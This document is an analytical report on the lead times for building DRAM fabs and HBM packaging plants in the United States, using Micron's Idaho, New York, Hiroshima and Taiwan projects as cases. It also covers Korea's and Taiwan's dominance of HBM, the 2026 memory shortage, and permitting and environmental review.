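# Building Advanced Memory Fabs and HBM Packaging Plants in the United States: Lead Times and Dependence on Foreign Supply

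## What HBM is and where it is made today

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits right beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States make nearly all of it. As of December 2026, all three make it in East Asia. The United States leads in AI computing, and its firms design most of the world's AI processors, but it imports the HBM that its AI computers use.

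The US government wants to change this, and Micron and SK hynix have begun building memory plants in the United States. These plants take years to build and longer to reach full output, and HBM needs two different kinds, fabs and packaging plants. Whether the country can supply HBM for its own AI processors in the 2030s therefore depends largely on construction schedules and on which kind of plant opens first.

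### DRAM, wafers and bandwidth

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory of computers. It holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and because the charge leaks away, the chip has to rewrite its contents many times a second. Factories called wafer fabs make DRAM on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, which they cut into hundreds of chips, or dies. Makers improve DRAM in steps called process nodes, each of which packs the memory cells more tightly and so fits more bits on a wafer. Micron calls its latest three nodes 1α, 1β and 1γ (one-alpha, one-beta, one-gamma); the Korean makers write 1a, 1b and 1c for roughly the same generations.

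HBM is a stack of eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Thousands of vertical wires run through the stack, which can exchange data over many more wires than ordinary memory. A module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in a server, uses 64 data wires, while a stack of HBM4, the generation that makers began to ship in volume in 2026, uses 2,048. The DDR5 module moves about 51 gigabytes per second at 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire. The HBM4 stack, at 8 gigabits per second on each wire, moves about 2 terabytes per second, forty times as much. A large AI processor carries eight such stacks.

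AI processors need the width because they do arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers. If a language model has to read 200 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), eight HBM4 stacks, which together deliver 16 terabytes per second, can supply them in 12.5 milliseconds. That limits a single reply to about 80 tokens per second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. Reading the same parameters over one DDR5 module would take about four seconds.

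Capacity sets a second limit. Eight stacks of 36 gigabytes hold 288 gigabytes, which leaves 88 for the data the model stores for every conversation it is serving at once. When that space is full, the operator has to serve fewer people or buy more processors. Micron (2026) told investors in June that all AI systems, whoever designs the processor, depend on memory for their performance. Micron sells memory, but the arithmetic above supports its claim. *U.S. threat of 100% memory chip tariff at odds with reality* (Lee Jae-lim, 2026) likewise describes the traffic between processor and memory as often the main bottleneck.

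### Four stages, mostly in Korea and Taiwan

HBM goes through four stages before it becomes part of an AI accelerator, the finished package of processor and memory. The first is making the DRAM wafers. HBM dies come from the same kind of fab as ordinary DRAM, on a recent node, but they use more area per bit, partly because the vertical wires take up space.

The second stage is making the base die, which is closer to a logic chip than to a memory chip. With HBM4, its production has begun to move out of the memory fabs. SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung uses its own contract-manufacturing arm. Micron still makes the part itself.

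The third stage is HBM packaging. The packaging plant grinds the DRAM wafers thinner than a human hair, stacks and bonds the dies on the base die, and tests the result. Bonding is delicate, and one bad die can spoil a whole stack. A different company usually handles the last stage, accelerator packaging, which places the HBM stacks and the processor side by side on a thin slab of dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, though several companies plan to add lines in Arizona.

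| Stage | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers for HBM | Korea (Icheon, Cheongju) | Korea (Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong) | Taiwan (Taichung, Taoyuan) and Japan (Hiroshima) |
| Base die for HBM4 | Taiwan (TSMC) | Korea (own foundry) | In-house, at its Asian fabs |
| HBM packaging | Korea (Icheon, Cheongju) | Korea (Cheonan area) | Taiwan (Taichung) |
| Accelerator packaging | Mostly Taiwan | Mostly Taiwan | Mostly Taiwan |

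HBM production in Korea follows a regular enough geographic pattern that the research firm Bernstein estimates each company's HBM sales from provincial export statistics. Its analysts attribute exports from South Chungcheong province, where Samsung does its packaging, to Samsung, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK hynix, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The same statistics show that 22 percent of Korea's HBM exports in September went to Malaysia. Malaysia has a large chip-assembly industry, so some accelerator packaging has probably spread there from Taiwan, but the statistics show only where the HBM was shipped.

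Micron's next additions are also in Asia. Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*, reported that the company expects a new plant at Tongluo, Taiwan, to start shipping in mid-2027, earlier than planned, and a packaging plant in Singapore to add to its HBM capacity from the first half of 2027.

Lee Jae-lim argues that memory makers stayed close to home because they compete on price. A contract manufacturer agrees terms with its customer before it makes a chip and can pass on part of a higher cost. Memory makers produce a standard product in advance and sell it on the open market, where the cheapest producer does best. So Samsung and SK hynix kept most of their fabs in Korea and went abroad mainly to China. This explains the past well but fits HBM less well, since makers sell HBM on contract, often a year ahead, to a few customers who test each supplier's product before they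 buy.

### Who holds the market

The HBM column shows revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026, the latest full set, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The DRAM column shows Counterpoint's latest revenue shares, for the third quarter, as reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Company | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
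|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | none listed | 9% |

The ranking of HBM suppliers is changing fast. In mid-2025 SK hynix had 64 percent of HBM revenue and Samsung had 15 percent. Bernstein estimates from export data that Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. According to Kwon, UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 percent of all HBM bits in 2027 and SK hynix 39 percent. This shift changes American dependence little, because the two Korean firms' combined share of HBM revenue was 79 percent in mid-2025 and 83 percent in mid-2026, and the UBS forecast gives them 80 percent of bits in 2027. Micron wants an HBM share close to its share of DRAM, which would be a little above 20 percent.

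The US government's estimate of two Korean companies' combined share of the overall DRAM market is higher than the market trackers' estimates. In December 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed extra duties on Korean goods. Its determination put the two companies' share of the world DRAM market at more than 70 percent, according to Lee Min-hyung's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026). The two must be Samsung and SK hynix, whose shares add up to 67 percent in Counterpoint's third-quarter figures. TrendForce puts their combined share at 66.5 percent, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). In Counterpoint's table, which starts in the second quarter of 2025, their share exceeded 70 percent only in that quarter, when it was 72 percent. The agency may have used older data or a different measure.

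The agency warned that such a concentration of memory production in Korea "could become a chokepoint" if a natural disaster or another disruption struck, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. That concern applies even if Korea's share is three or four percentage points higher or lower.

Market share is counted by the company that sells the chips, not by where they are made. SK hynix makes some ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, China. Micron, an American company, has 21 percent of the DRAM market, but its leading-edge wafers come from Taiwan and Japan. If a blockade or an earthquake cut off Taiwan, Micron's HBM supply would stop, along with much of the world's accelerator packaging. Micron's nationality still matters because the US government has more influence over it than over a Korean firm. Micron also develops new DRAM nodes at its headquarters in Boise,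 Idaho, although that work does not supply HBM to data centres.

### What the United States makes

The main American source of DRAM is Micron's fab in Manassas, Virginia, which has made memory for more than two decades. Micron spent more than $2 billion on the plant and started production on the 1α node there in 2026. In an announcement published by I-Connect007, Micron calls 1α the most advanced memory technology ever produced in the United States and promises qualified output (output that has passed the tests for sale) by the end of the year. The investment will quadruple the plant's supply of DDR4 wafers.

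DDR4 is the generation of ordinary memory before DDR5. Micron's Manassas fab makes it, along with a low-power equivalent, for cars, aircraft, weapons, factory equipment and medical devices, whose makers want the same part for many years. None of it goes into an AI accelerator. The fab's node is not too old for HBM, since Samsung built its HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, on its own 1a node. Manassas is outside the HBM supply chain because Micron has given the line to other products and nobody in the United States yet packages HBM in volume. American production of HBM is practically zero for now. SK hynix broke ground on a packaging plant in Indiana only in August 2026, and Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027.

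### The trade ratio and the 2026 shortage

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and HBM needs more wafers per bit. The trade ratio is the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. Larger dies and stacking losses raise it. Micron has in the past put it at about three for HBM3E against DDR5 on the same node, and its chief executive, Mehrotra, said on the June call that it rises with every HBM generation.

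If a maker moves 20 percent of its wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of three, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20 percent. Those wafers yield a third as many bits of HBM, or 6.7 percent of the maker's former output, so total bits drop by about 13 percent. If the ratio then rises to four and customers want the same amount of HBM, the maker needs 26.7 percent of its wafers for it, and ordinary DRAM output falls by another 6.7 percentage points. By reducing the supply of ordinary DRAM in this way, AI demand raises the price of memory for phones and cars.

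Ordinary DRAM prices rose so much in 2026 that by mid-year HBM sold at near price parity with ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). If that parity holds per bit, a wafer of HBM at a trade ratio of three earns about a third of what the same wafer would earn as ordinary DRAM, before packaging costs. According to TrendForce's analysis, SK hynix moved some capacity back to ordinary memory when its HBM4 ran late. The owner of a new American fab that could make HBM would therefore weigh it against other products that might earn more.

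A general shortage drove those prices. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4 percent on the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Nearly all of the growth came from higher prices. Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government for permission to use chips from China's CXMT, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

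On the June call, Mehrotra said he expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but "we currently do not have line of sight" to when it would catch up with demand. He blamed the rising trade ratio and the slow construction of new fabs, which face shortages of skilled trades, permits and power. Micron benefits if its customers expect shortages, so its contracts are better evidence than his remark. By then it had signed 16 long-term agreements that bind customers to buy set volumes, generally for three years in the car industry and to the end of 2030 elsewhere. Counterpoint's analysts, who sell no memory, also expect tight supply because the big new fabs will not start up before 2028.

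Investors have grown less sure, and by late November shares in Samsung and SK hynix had fallen to about half their peaks despite record profits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* noted that, according to both companies' reports, contract volumes can change with demand. Samsung has nonetheless effectively sold all the HBM it can make in 2027. The US Trade Representative fears a glut could arrive as soon as Korea's new fabs open. That would make imported memory cheap just as the American plants, with their higher costs, were looking for customers.

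## What a lead time measures

A lead time is the time between two events in a project, but people who quote one often name only the finish, or neither event. This makes it hard to compare published forecasts of when the American plants will start to supply customers, and whether the plants open during a shortage or a glut depends on that date. The lead time for a single new fab in Idaho can be under four years or more than six, depending on which events are chosen, even when everyone agrees on the dates.

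### Eight events in the life of a fab

ID1 is the first of two fabs that Micron is building at its headquarters in Boise. Micron (2022) announced it on 1 September 2022, soon after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip plants in the United States. The budget was about $15 billion through the end of the decade. Eight events can mark the start or end of a lead time for such a project, and ID1 has a date for most of them.

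| Event | What has happened by then | Date at ID1 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company has named a site and a budget, and can still wait or cancel | 1 September 2022 |
| Permits | Authorities have approved the building and its effects on land, water and air | Many approvals, no single date |
| Groundbreaking | Officials have held a ceremony, or earthworks have begun | 12 September 2022 (ceremony) |
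| First concrete | Work on the foundations has begun | 5 October 2023 |
| Cleanroom ready | The first part of the cleanroom can take tools | 2026 for the end of construction (forecast) |
| First wafer output | The first finished wafers have left the line | Mid-2027 (forecast) |
| Customer qualification | A customer has tested and approved the product from this line | Late 2027 or 2028 (inference) |
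| Volume supply | The fab adds noticeably to the maker's total output | 2028 (inference) |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. *Micron begins construction of US$15 billion DRAM fab in Boise* (Clarke, 2023) dated the first concrete to 5 October 2023, Micron's 45th anniversary, so the company probably chose the day for the occasion. According to Micron, the 70,000-ton steel frame was complete in late 2025. KIVI-TV's *Everything you need to know about Micron's massive Boise manufacturing expansion* gave 2026 for the end of construction and 2027 for the first chips. On its June 2026 call, Micron told investors that first wafers were on track for mid-2027.

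The 2028 date for volume supply rests partly on Mehrotra's expectation that the industry's supply will improve gradually that year. Micron's 2024 plans also support it. Under those plans, ID1 would start producing DRAM in calendar 2026 and add meaningful supply in the fiscal year that began in September 2026. The midpoints of those two periods are about eight months apart, and adding that gap to mid-2027 gives early 2028.

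### How reports mix the events

A groundbreaking is the least reliable of the eight. Micron held the Boise ceremony eleven days after the announcement, although it did not plan to start construction until early 2023 (Micron, 2022). Construction started in October 2023, when Mehrotra said in a Micron release that it was "just a year since we first broke ground here in Boise".

Micron broke ground at its New York site in January 2026 and celebrated the first concrete in July, after almost six months of site preparation. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, covered the July pour under a headline in which the fab "breaks ground ahead of schedule". A lead time counted from July would leave out the earlier site work.

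Reporters also mix up the end point of a lead time. In September 2022 Micron promised cleanroom space in phases from 2025, its first DRAM output that same year and a ramp over the rest of the decade. *Micron's $15 Billion to Fund First New U.S. Memory Fab in Decades*, in Electronic Design, described this as full production starting in phases in 2025. Micron had contributed to the confusion with a timeline graphic that showed "production facilities" coming online from 2025 and did not mention wafers.

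Shilov (2024), in *Micron*, made the opposite mistake. Micron had told investors that ID1 would add no meaningful supply until fiscal 2027, and he concluded that the fab would start operating between September 2026 and September 2027. But a fab has to run for some time before its output is large enough to matter, so Micron's statement implied an earlier start. A mid-2027 start falls within his window only because the schedule has since slipped. He also thought the new dates matched the original plan, which he recalled as fabs online by the end of the decade. Micron had planned to spend the money by then, but it had expected the first DRAM in 2025.

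A correct date can mislead if it doesn't specify the event. In March 2026 a banner on Micron's half-finished building read "Coming 2026", according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S.’s biggest memory-chip maker, Boise’s Micron, booms as never before*, while Micron expected output in 2027. The two dates are consistent if the banner referred to the building rather than to output.

### One fab, many lead times

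Subtracting these dates gives the lead times for ID1. Where Micron has given only a season or a year, the lead time is a range.

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | First concrete | 13 |
| Steel frame complete | First wafer output | 18–21 |
| First concrete | First wafer output | 45 |
| First concrete | Volume supply | 51–63 |
| Announcement | First wafer output | 58 |
| Announcement | Volume supply | 64–76 |

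Lead times of less than four years and about six years could both describe ID1, depending on how they are measured. Inconsistent measurement makes comparisons between countries misleading. If an analyst counted an American fab from its announcement and a Korean one from its first concrete, the American fab would look 13 months slower even if both had exactly ID1's history.

The right start and end points depend on the question. The time from first concrete to a working cleanroom best measures how fast a contractor builds, because it excludes the company's hesitation beforehand and its process engineers' troubles afterwards. For American dependence on foreign memory, the relevant end point is volume supply. If a fab has not yet been announced, the relevant start is its announcement, although that omits the months a company spends choosing a site. For a fab already under way, only the remaining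 time matters. As of December 2026, ID1 is about seven months from its first wafers if Micron keeps to its forecast.

### How ID1's dates moved

The 2022 plan called for construction to start in early 2023 and DRAM output to begin in 2025. Construction started in October 2023, at least half a year late, but Micron still planned to have the first cleanroom space in 2025. By May 2024, Micron's project page gave separate dates for the fab being "operational", in 2025, and for the start of DRAM output, in 2026.

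The June 2024 guidance of no meaningful supply until fiscal 2027 (September 2026 to August 2027) was not necessarily another delay. It was compatible with output from 2026, because the start of output and the arrival of meaningful supply are different events.

The actual delay appeared later. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from September, Mehrotra said he expected first wafer output in the second half of 2027. Three months later, in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), he moved it up to the middle of 2027, and that date had not changed as of June 2026.

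Measured from the middle of each window, the date of first output moved 12 months later (from 2025 to 2026), then 15 months later (to the second half of 2027), then about 3 months earlier, for a net delay of about two years. Each step could be off by half a year, since "2025" might have meant January or December.

### The memory slump and slow building

Market conditions seem to account for the first 12 months. Memory prices were falling when Micron announced the fab, and the company acknowledged in its groundbreaking release that near-term demand was weak. Shilov traced the later production dates to the spending cuts that Micron began in 2023. In fiscal 2024 the company spent less on wafer tools than the year before, and it told investors that it would time the equipment for its new fabs to match demand. This makes commercial sense because an empty building costs far less to hold than one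 full of machines that lose value every year.

Waiting for subsidies may explain some of the same delay. Micron applied for its CHIPS grants for Idaho and New York in August 2023, two months before the first concrete was poured, and said that the grants and tax credits allowed such projects to start in the United States at a competitive cost. A company in that position has a reason to go slowly until it is likely to get the money. The dates fit either explanation, and probably both contributed.

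Weak demand is a less plausible explanation for the next 15 months of delay, which Micron announced in September 2025 in the same remarks in which it reported record fiscal-year revenue of $37.4 billion, up nearly 50 percent. Micron had also been spending more on construction. Shilov reported that at least half of the planned rise in capital spending for fiscal 2025, more than $2 billion, would go to building the new fabs in Idaho and New York, and construction in New York had not yet begun. Progress at the site is also consistent with a construction delay. The steel frame was not complete until late 2025, too late to meet the original plan for cleanroom space that year, regardless of memory prices.

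Still, construction caused at most 15 months of the delay. In June 2024 Micron was keeping its option to buy tools late, and a contractor who follows a slow plan in a bad year cannot recover all the lost time when conditions improve. Splitting the delay at first concrete gives another estimate. ID1 started about 8 months late, and Micron now expects to take 45 months from first concrete to first wafers, compared with about 29 in the original plan. This puts 16 of the 24 months of delay after the start of construction, but the slump caused some of those, because Micron was still limiting its equipment spending when the foundations went in.

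Roughly a third to a half of the delay came from the slump and the wait for subsidy, and most of the rest came from building. The sources do not allow a finer split. The distinction matters for forecasts because high memory prices can remove the first kind of delay but have much less effect on the second. In late 2025 customers wanted more memory than Micron could make, and the company was bringing forward equipment orders across its plants. This shortened ID1's schedule by about three months.

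Micron reached a construction milestone in the summer of 2025, and the government released part of the company's CHIPS grant in return. Micron can receive up to $6.4 billion in direct funding for its American fabs. Because payments are tied to milestones, they give outsiders better evidence of progress than ceremonies or press releases do.

### What ID2 gains from sharing the site

Micron announced its second Idaho fab, ID2, in 2025 and had begun designing it by that summer. Its published completion dates for the fab refer to three different milestones. In September 2025 Micron said ID2 would provide "additional capacity beyond 2028". In December it said the fab would be "operational by the end of 2028". In June 2026 it projected first wafer output in late 2028.

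Only the last of these is clear. In 2024, Micron used "operational" for ID1 to mean a stage a full year before DRAM output. If the December statement meant the same stage, it implied that ID2's first wafers would come at the end of 2029.

Work on ID2 began with excavating the hard basalt under the Boise campus. By February 2026 crews were setting off a dynamite blast every day at 4:30 and hauling away the debris, Micron vice president Scott Gatzemeier told KIVI-TV. In June Micron described construction of both Idaho fabs as well underway, and in August Boise State Public Radio's *Micron announces new $10 billion research facility in Boise* (2026) also reported both as under construction.

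If construction started in the first half of 2026, ID2 will take 28 to 36 months from that point to produce its first wafers, compared with 45 months for ID1. Measured from the announcement, ID2's lead time will be between three and four years, compared with almost five for ID1.

The shared site explains only part of the difference. ID2 can reuse much of ID1's design, and its builders can use the existing roads, power connections and trained workforce. The second fab still needs its own excavation, as the daily blasting shows. Micron also stresses that its research fab is nearby, but this cannot explain any of the gap, because ID1 is near it too.

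Market conditions also differed, as work on ID1 started in a slump and work on ID2 started in the worst memory shortage in years, with customers paying deposits for future supply. Micron's new fab in Singapore, started in the same boom as ID2, will make NAND, the flash memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Micron invests US$24bil in Singapore to boost chip output* (2026), Micron expects wafers in the second half of 2028, 29 to 35 months after it began building in January 2026. That is almost the same lead time as ID2's, even though the Singapore fab has no ID1 next door. The comparison is loose because flash uses a different process and Singapore is a different place to build, but it suggests that starting in a boom accounts for much of the time ID2 seems to save because of its site.

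ID2's schedule also calls for caution, because its planned time from construction to first wafers is about what Micron originally planned for ID1, which has needed some 16 months more. ID2 has a better chance of staying on schedule, because Micron has money and recent experience building at that site. In September 2026 Mehrotra announced extra construction spending for fiscal 2027, most of it to speed up cleanroom space from late 2028 on (Asianet Newsable, *MU Stock Drops After Hours*, 2026). ID2 is due in that period, though so are other Micron cleanrooms. Until ID2 receives its first tools, however, its late-2028 date is still a plan made at the same stage as ID1's, which proved optimistic.

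### Greenfield fabs, extensions and converted buildings

What a lead time covers depends on the type of project. A greenfield fab is a new plant on a new site, where the company has to bring in everything from power lines to technicians. An extension adds cleanroom space to a plant that already makes chips and has its own staff, suppliers and approved processes. In a conversion, a company buys and refits an existing building, so the lead time starts at the purchase and is mostly spent installing and tuning the tools.

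Micron calls its Idaho and New York fabs greenfield. The term fits ID1 a little loosely, because Micron has been based at the site for decades, but the research fab there does not produce in volume and could not supply a production workforce for the new plant. ID2 is between a greenfield fab and an extension.

| Project | Type | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID1, Idaho | Greenfield | First concrete, October 2023 | First wafers, mid-2027 | 45 |
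| ID2, Idaho | New fab beside ID1 | Construction, first half of 2026 | First wafers, late 2028 | 28–36 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Extension | Groundbreaking, by July 2026 | Tools move in, second half of 2028 | 24–30 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Converted building | Purchase plan, January 2026 | Product shipments, mid-2027 | 17 |

All four finish dates are forecasts, and they do not all mark the same event. Hiroshima looks quicker than ID2 only because its lead time ends at equipment move-in, an earlier milestone than the one used for ID2. According to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026), the first phase is a cleanroom of about 300,000 square feet, half the size Micron planned for ID1, and equipment will move in during the second half of 2028. The first wafers must come later, perhaps in 2029. An extension needs foundations, walls and air handling like any other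 fab, and Micron's dates do not show that it builds faster in Japan than in Idaho.

An extension saves time before and after construction because the company already has the land, a working relationship with the local authorities, and engineers who know the process. When Micron installed its first EUV machine, a lithography tool that prints the finest circuit patterns, in Japan in 2025, it claimed the fastest installation of any such machine in the world. A crew at a new site first has to learn how to install one.

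The converted building at Tongluo has the shortest lead time because its cleanroom already existed. Its advantage is larger than the table shows, since its 17 months run to product shipments, while ID1's count stops at first wafers and its shipments will come some time later. The United States has little to convert or extend in the same way. Its one high-volume DRAM plant, at Manassas, is busy making older memory, and the fabs that Micron intends for leading-edge DRAM are all new buildings. Most American capacity will therefore have the longer lead time of new construction.

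## Permits, construction and labour: from chosen site to working cleanroom

Before a fab can receive its first machines, its owner must choose a site, get the project through environmental review, arrange power and water, prepare the ground, put up the building and fit out the cleanroom. Several of these stages can overlap. Micron's project at Clay, New York, north of Syracuse, is a good example because a public review documented its schedule, soil and labour needs. Micron announced the project in October 2022, a month after announcing ID1, and expects its first wafers in 2030, about three years after ID1's.

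### Choosing a site

Few places meet the requirements for a modern fab listed in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A fab needs a large plot with little earthquake risk or vibration, about five million gallons of water a day and, at the leading edge, as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also needs skilled workers, an international airport and room nearby for suppliers.

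A local government can do much of the site search in advance. Onondaga County, which includes Clay, began studying industrial sites in the early 1990s and chose the White Pine Commerce Park, which is close to a highway and to power and water lines. The county failed for decades to develop the park and eventually enlarged it to attract chipmakers, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). In 2021 the county finished a general environmental study of chipmaking there. But woods and wetlands covered much of the site, and Micron still needed a full review of its own plans.

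### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions, including funding large projects. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* describes three levels of review. Routine actions are exempt, actions with little expected harm get a short environmental assessment, and the rest need a detailed environmental impact statement.

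Clay needed a full environmental impact statement under both state and federal law. The Commerce Department had to review the project because Micron wanted a CHIPS grant, and the county's industrial development agency had to review it because Micron wanted the agency's land and tax breaks. The Army Corps of Engineers had to approve the filling of wetlands. Fourteen state and local bodies had a formal role in the state review.

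Micron applied to the county agency in June 2023 and to the Commerce Department that August. It had planned to break ground in June 2024 but did not. A year later, TrendForce's *Micron's $100B Mega Fab Reportedly Delays Again* (2025) reported a fourth delay, after both agencies asked for more time to finish the draft statement. Two endangered bat species also lived in the park, and Micron planned to secure land for them elsewhere.

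The agencies published the draft in June 2025 and took comments until 11 August, and the county agency accepted the final version on 7 November. New York's environmental regulator issued nine permits on 12 December, as ConstructConnect reported, and the Commerce Department gave its approval four days later. Micron broke ground on 16 January 2026.

Crews had to fell the trees before the Indiana bat returned to roost in April, according to WRVO's *Micron environmental report gets final approval, but construction could be delayed* (2025). If the approvals had come four months later, the felling would probably have had to wait until the bats left in the autumn, which could have delayed Micron's work on site by about nine months.

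ID1 had a much easier review. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024) was the shorter kind of environmental review document, and its 30-day comment period opened in July 2024, nine months after ID1's first concrete was poured. Micron was building on its own campus and could start before the government had decided on the grant. At Clay, other agencies could not issue permits for felling trees and filling wetlands until the county had finished its review.

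News of a lawsuit followed within days of the groundbreaking. Jobs to Move America, a national advocacy group, and Neighbors for a Better Micron, a residents' group, argued that the agencies had not properly considered wetlands, flooding, pollution, energy use and alternatives (Abbott, 2026, *As officials celebrate Micron's groundbreaking*). On 31 July the two groups filed a second petition, in a state court in Albany, claiming that the plant could discharge "forever chemicals", which hardly break down in nature, into the Oneida River (TechSpot, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab could discharge*).

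At a hearing in late August, the neighbours asked for a new environmental review, and the judge set no date for a ruling (Bullard, 2026, *Micron project neighbors ask judge for new environmental review*). The neighbours have said they want stronger protections and do not want to stop the project (Bullard, 2026, *Lawsuit aims to force Micron to add more environmental protections*). Work continued through the summer, but a ruling against the county could still cause delay because other agencies relied on its review when they issued their permits.

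### Power, water and ground

Utilities can build their connections while the fab goes up, but the work takes almost as long as building the fab. In October 2025 state regulators approved a two-mile, 345-kilovolt underground power line from an enlarged substation to the Clay site, according to Engineering News-Record. The draft statement gave two years for the power works and three for a gas line. The county also plans a new treatment plant for the fab's wastewater, with the first stage of construction running from 2026 to 2029. An existing plant will take the wastewater from start-up until the new one is ready.

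These dates limit how much Micron can gain by building faster. In the draft schedule, the gas line would have been finished only about a quarter before the fab began operating. First wafers in 2030 leave more slack.

The soil at Clay cannot carry buildings of this size. To prepare the ground for all four planned fabs, Micron has to remove 1.5 million cubic yards of soil and bring in nine million cubic yards of fill. At 15 cubic yards a truck, the fill alone would take 600,000 loads, so Micron planned a rail spur next to the site. Micron also wanted to build from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day. The town's rules did not allow this when the draft came out, and Micron was negotiating an exception.

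Crews cleared 680 acres at Micron's site in Clay, New York, in the first six months, according to WRVO's *Micron celebrates faster-than-expected progress at Clay chip fab plant* (2026). By May 2026 they were doing bulk excavation, Nehme told the county legislature on Micron's behalf in *Micron NY Update* (2026).

### Concrete, steel and cleanroom

Workers began placing the first foundations at Clay on 9 July 2026, according to Engineering News-Record's *Foundation Work Begins on Micron's $100B New York Semiconductor Megafab*. They drill piers into the bedrock, pour concrete slabs on top and raise a frame of precast concrete. They then enclose the building from the bottom up, adding pipes, ducts and wiring to each floor as they finish enclosing it. The draft statement allowed about a year for the foundations and the outer building, which looks optimistic because ID1 took about two years from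 first concrete to a complete steel frame.

Most of the remaining work is inside the fab or in the buildings around it. Each Clay fab will have 600,000 square feet of cleanroom and another 600,000 square feet of support space. Separate buildings will purify water, store chemicals and supply power and cooling, and on-site plants will extract nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air.

Micron can then bring in the tools. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, according to VerWey. In the draft schedule, Micron allowed three quarters between bringing in the first tools and starting operations. Tom's Hardware's *Micron says New York chipmaking fabs still on track* (2025) put the usual time to equip a fab fully at 12 to 24 months, but a company can start production with only some of its tools installed.

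| Stage at Clay | Dates | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | June 2023 – December 2025 | Design, funding, planning of utilities |
| Power works | Late 2025 – late 2027 (plan) | All work on the site |
| Wastewater plant, first stage | 2026 – 2029 (plan) | All work on the site |
| Ground preparation | January – July 2026, up to first concrete | Utility works |
| Foundations and outer building | From July 2026, about a year (plan) | Pipes and wiring on finished floors |
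| Interior, cleanroom and tools | Until first wafers in 2030 (plan) | Building work on the next fab |

### Did the schedule slip in November 2025?

The final environmental statement contained a new schedule for Clay, and reporters disagreed about whether it was a delay.

| Milestone | Draft, June 2025 | Revised schedule, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 construction starts | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
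| Fab 1 construction ends | Q2 2028 | Q3 2030 |
| Fab 2 construction starts | Q3 2028 | Q4 2030 |
| Fab 2 construction ends | Q4 2030 | Q4 2033 |

In *Micron chip factories in Upstate NY will be delayed by 2-3 years*, Nenni reposted a Syracuse.com report that the first fab would open in late 2030 instead of mid-2028. Construction Dive and the Central New York Business Journal also described the new dates as a postponement. But Tom's Hardware updated its article on 11 November to say there were no delays. In its reading, Micron's mid-2025 plans already implied construction from late 2026 and production around 2030.

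The final statement caused part of the confusion. According to Cleanroom Technology's *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York*, it included a "potential revised" schedule but kept the older sentence saying that Fabs 1 and 2 would be operational by 2029 and 2030.

Micron delayed both fabs, though the first by less than headlines suggested. It told WRVO that it had updated its operational milestones because of how long new American fabs had taken across the industry. Its amended CHIPS agreement also gave it about two more years to start operating Fabs 1 and 2. The headline figure of two to three years for Fab 1 seems to compare different events. In the draft, the building would be ready for tools in mid-2028 and operations would start in early 2029. The revised end date of late 2030 probably includes tool installation, since Micron expects its first wafers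 that year. Comparing the start of operations in both plans gives a delay of one to two years. The delay for Fab 2 is clearer, at about three years.

County Executive Ryan McMahon called the new dates a possible worst case and said the first fab would be finished in 2029. But Micron's latest dates, in its May 2026 slides for the county, put the first wafer in 2030, as did Verdict's *Micron breaks ground on $100bn megafab project in US* in January. WRVO's report on the first concrete gave 2028 or 2029 for production. A 2028 start would come at most 29 months after first concrete. Micron originally planned on 29 months for ID1, and that proved far too short. If Clay takes the 45 months that Micron now expects for ID1, its first wafers will come around April 2030.

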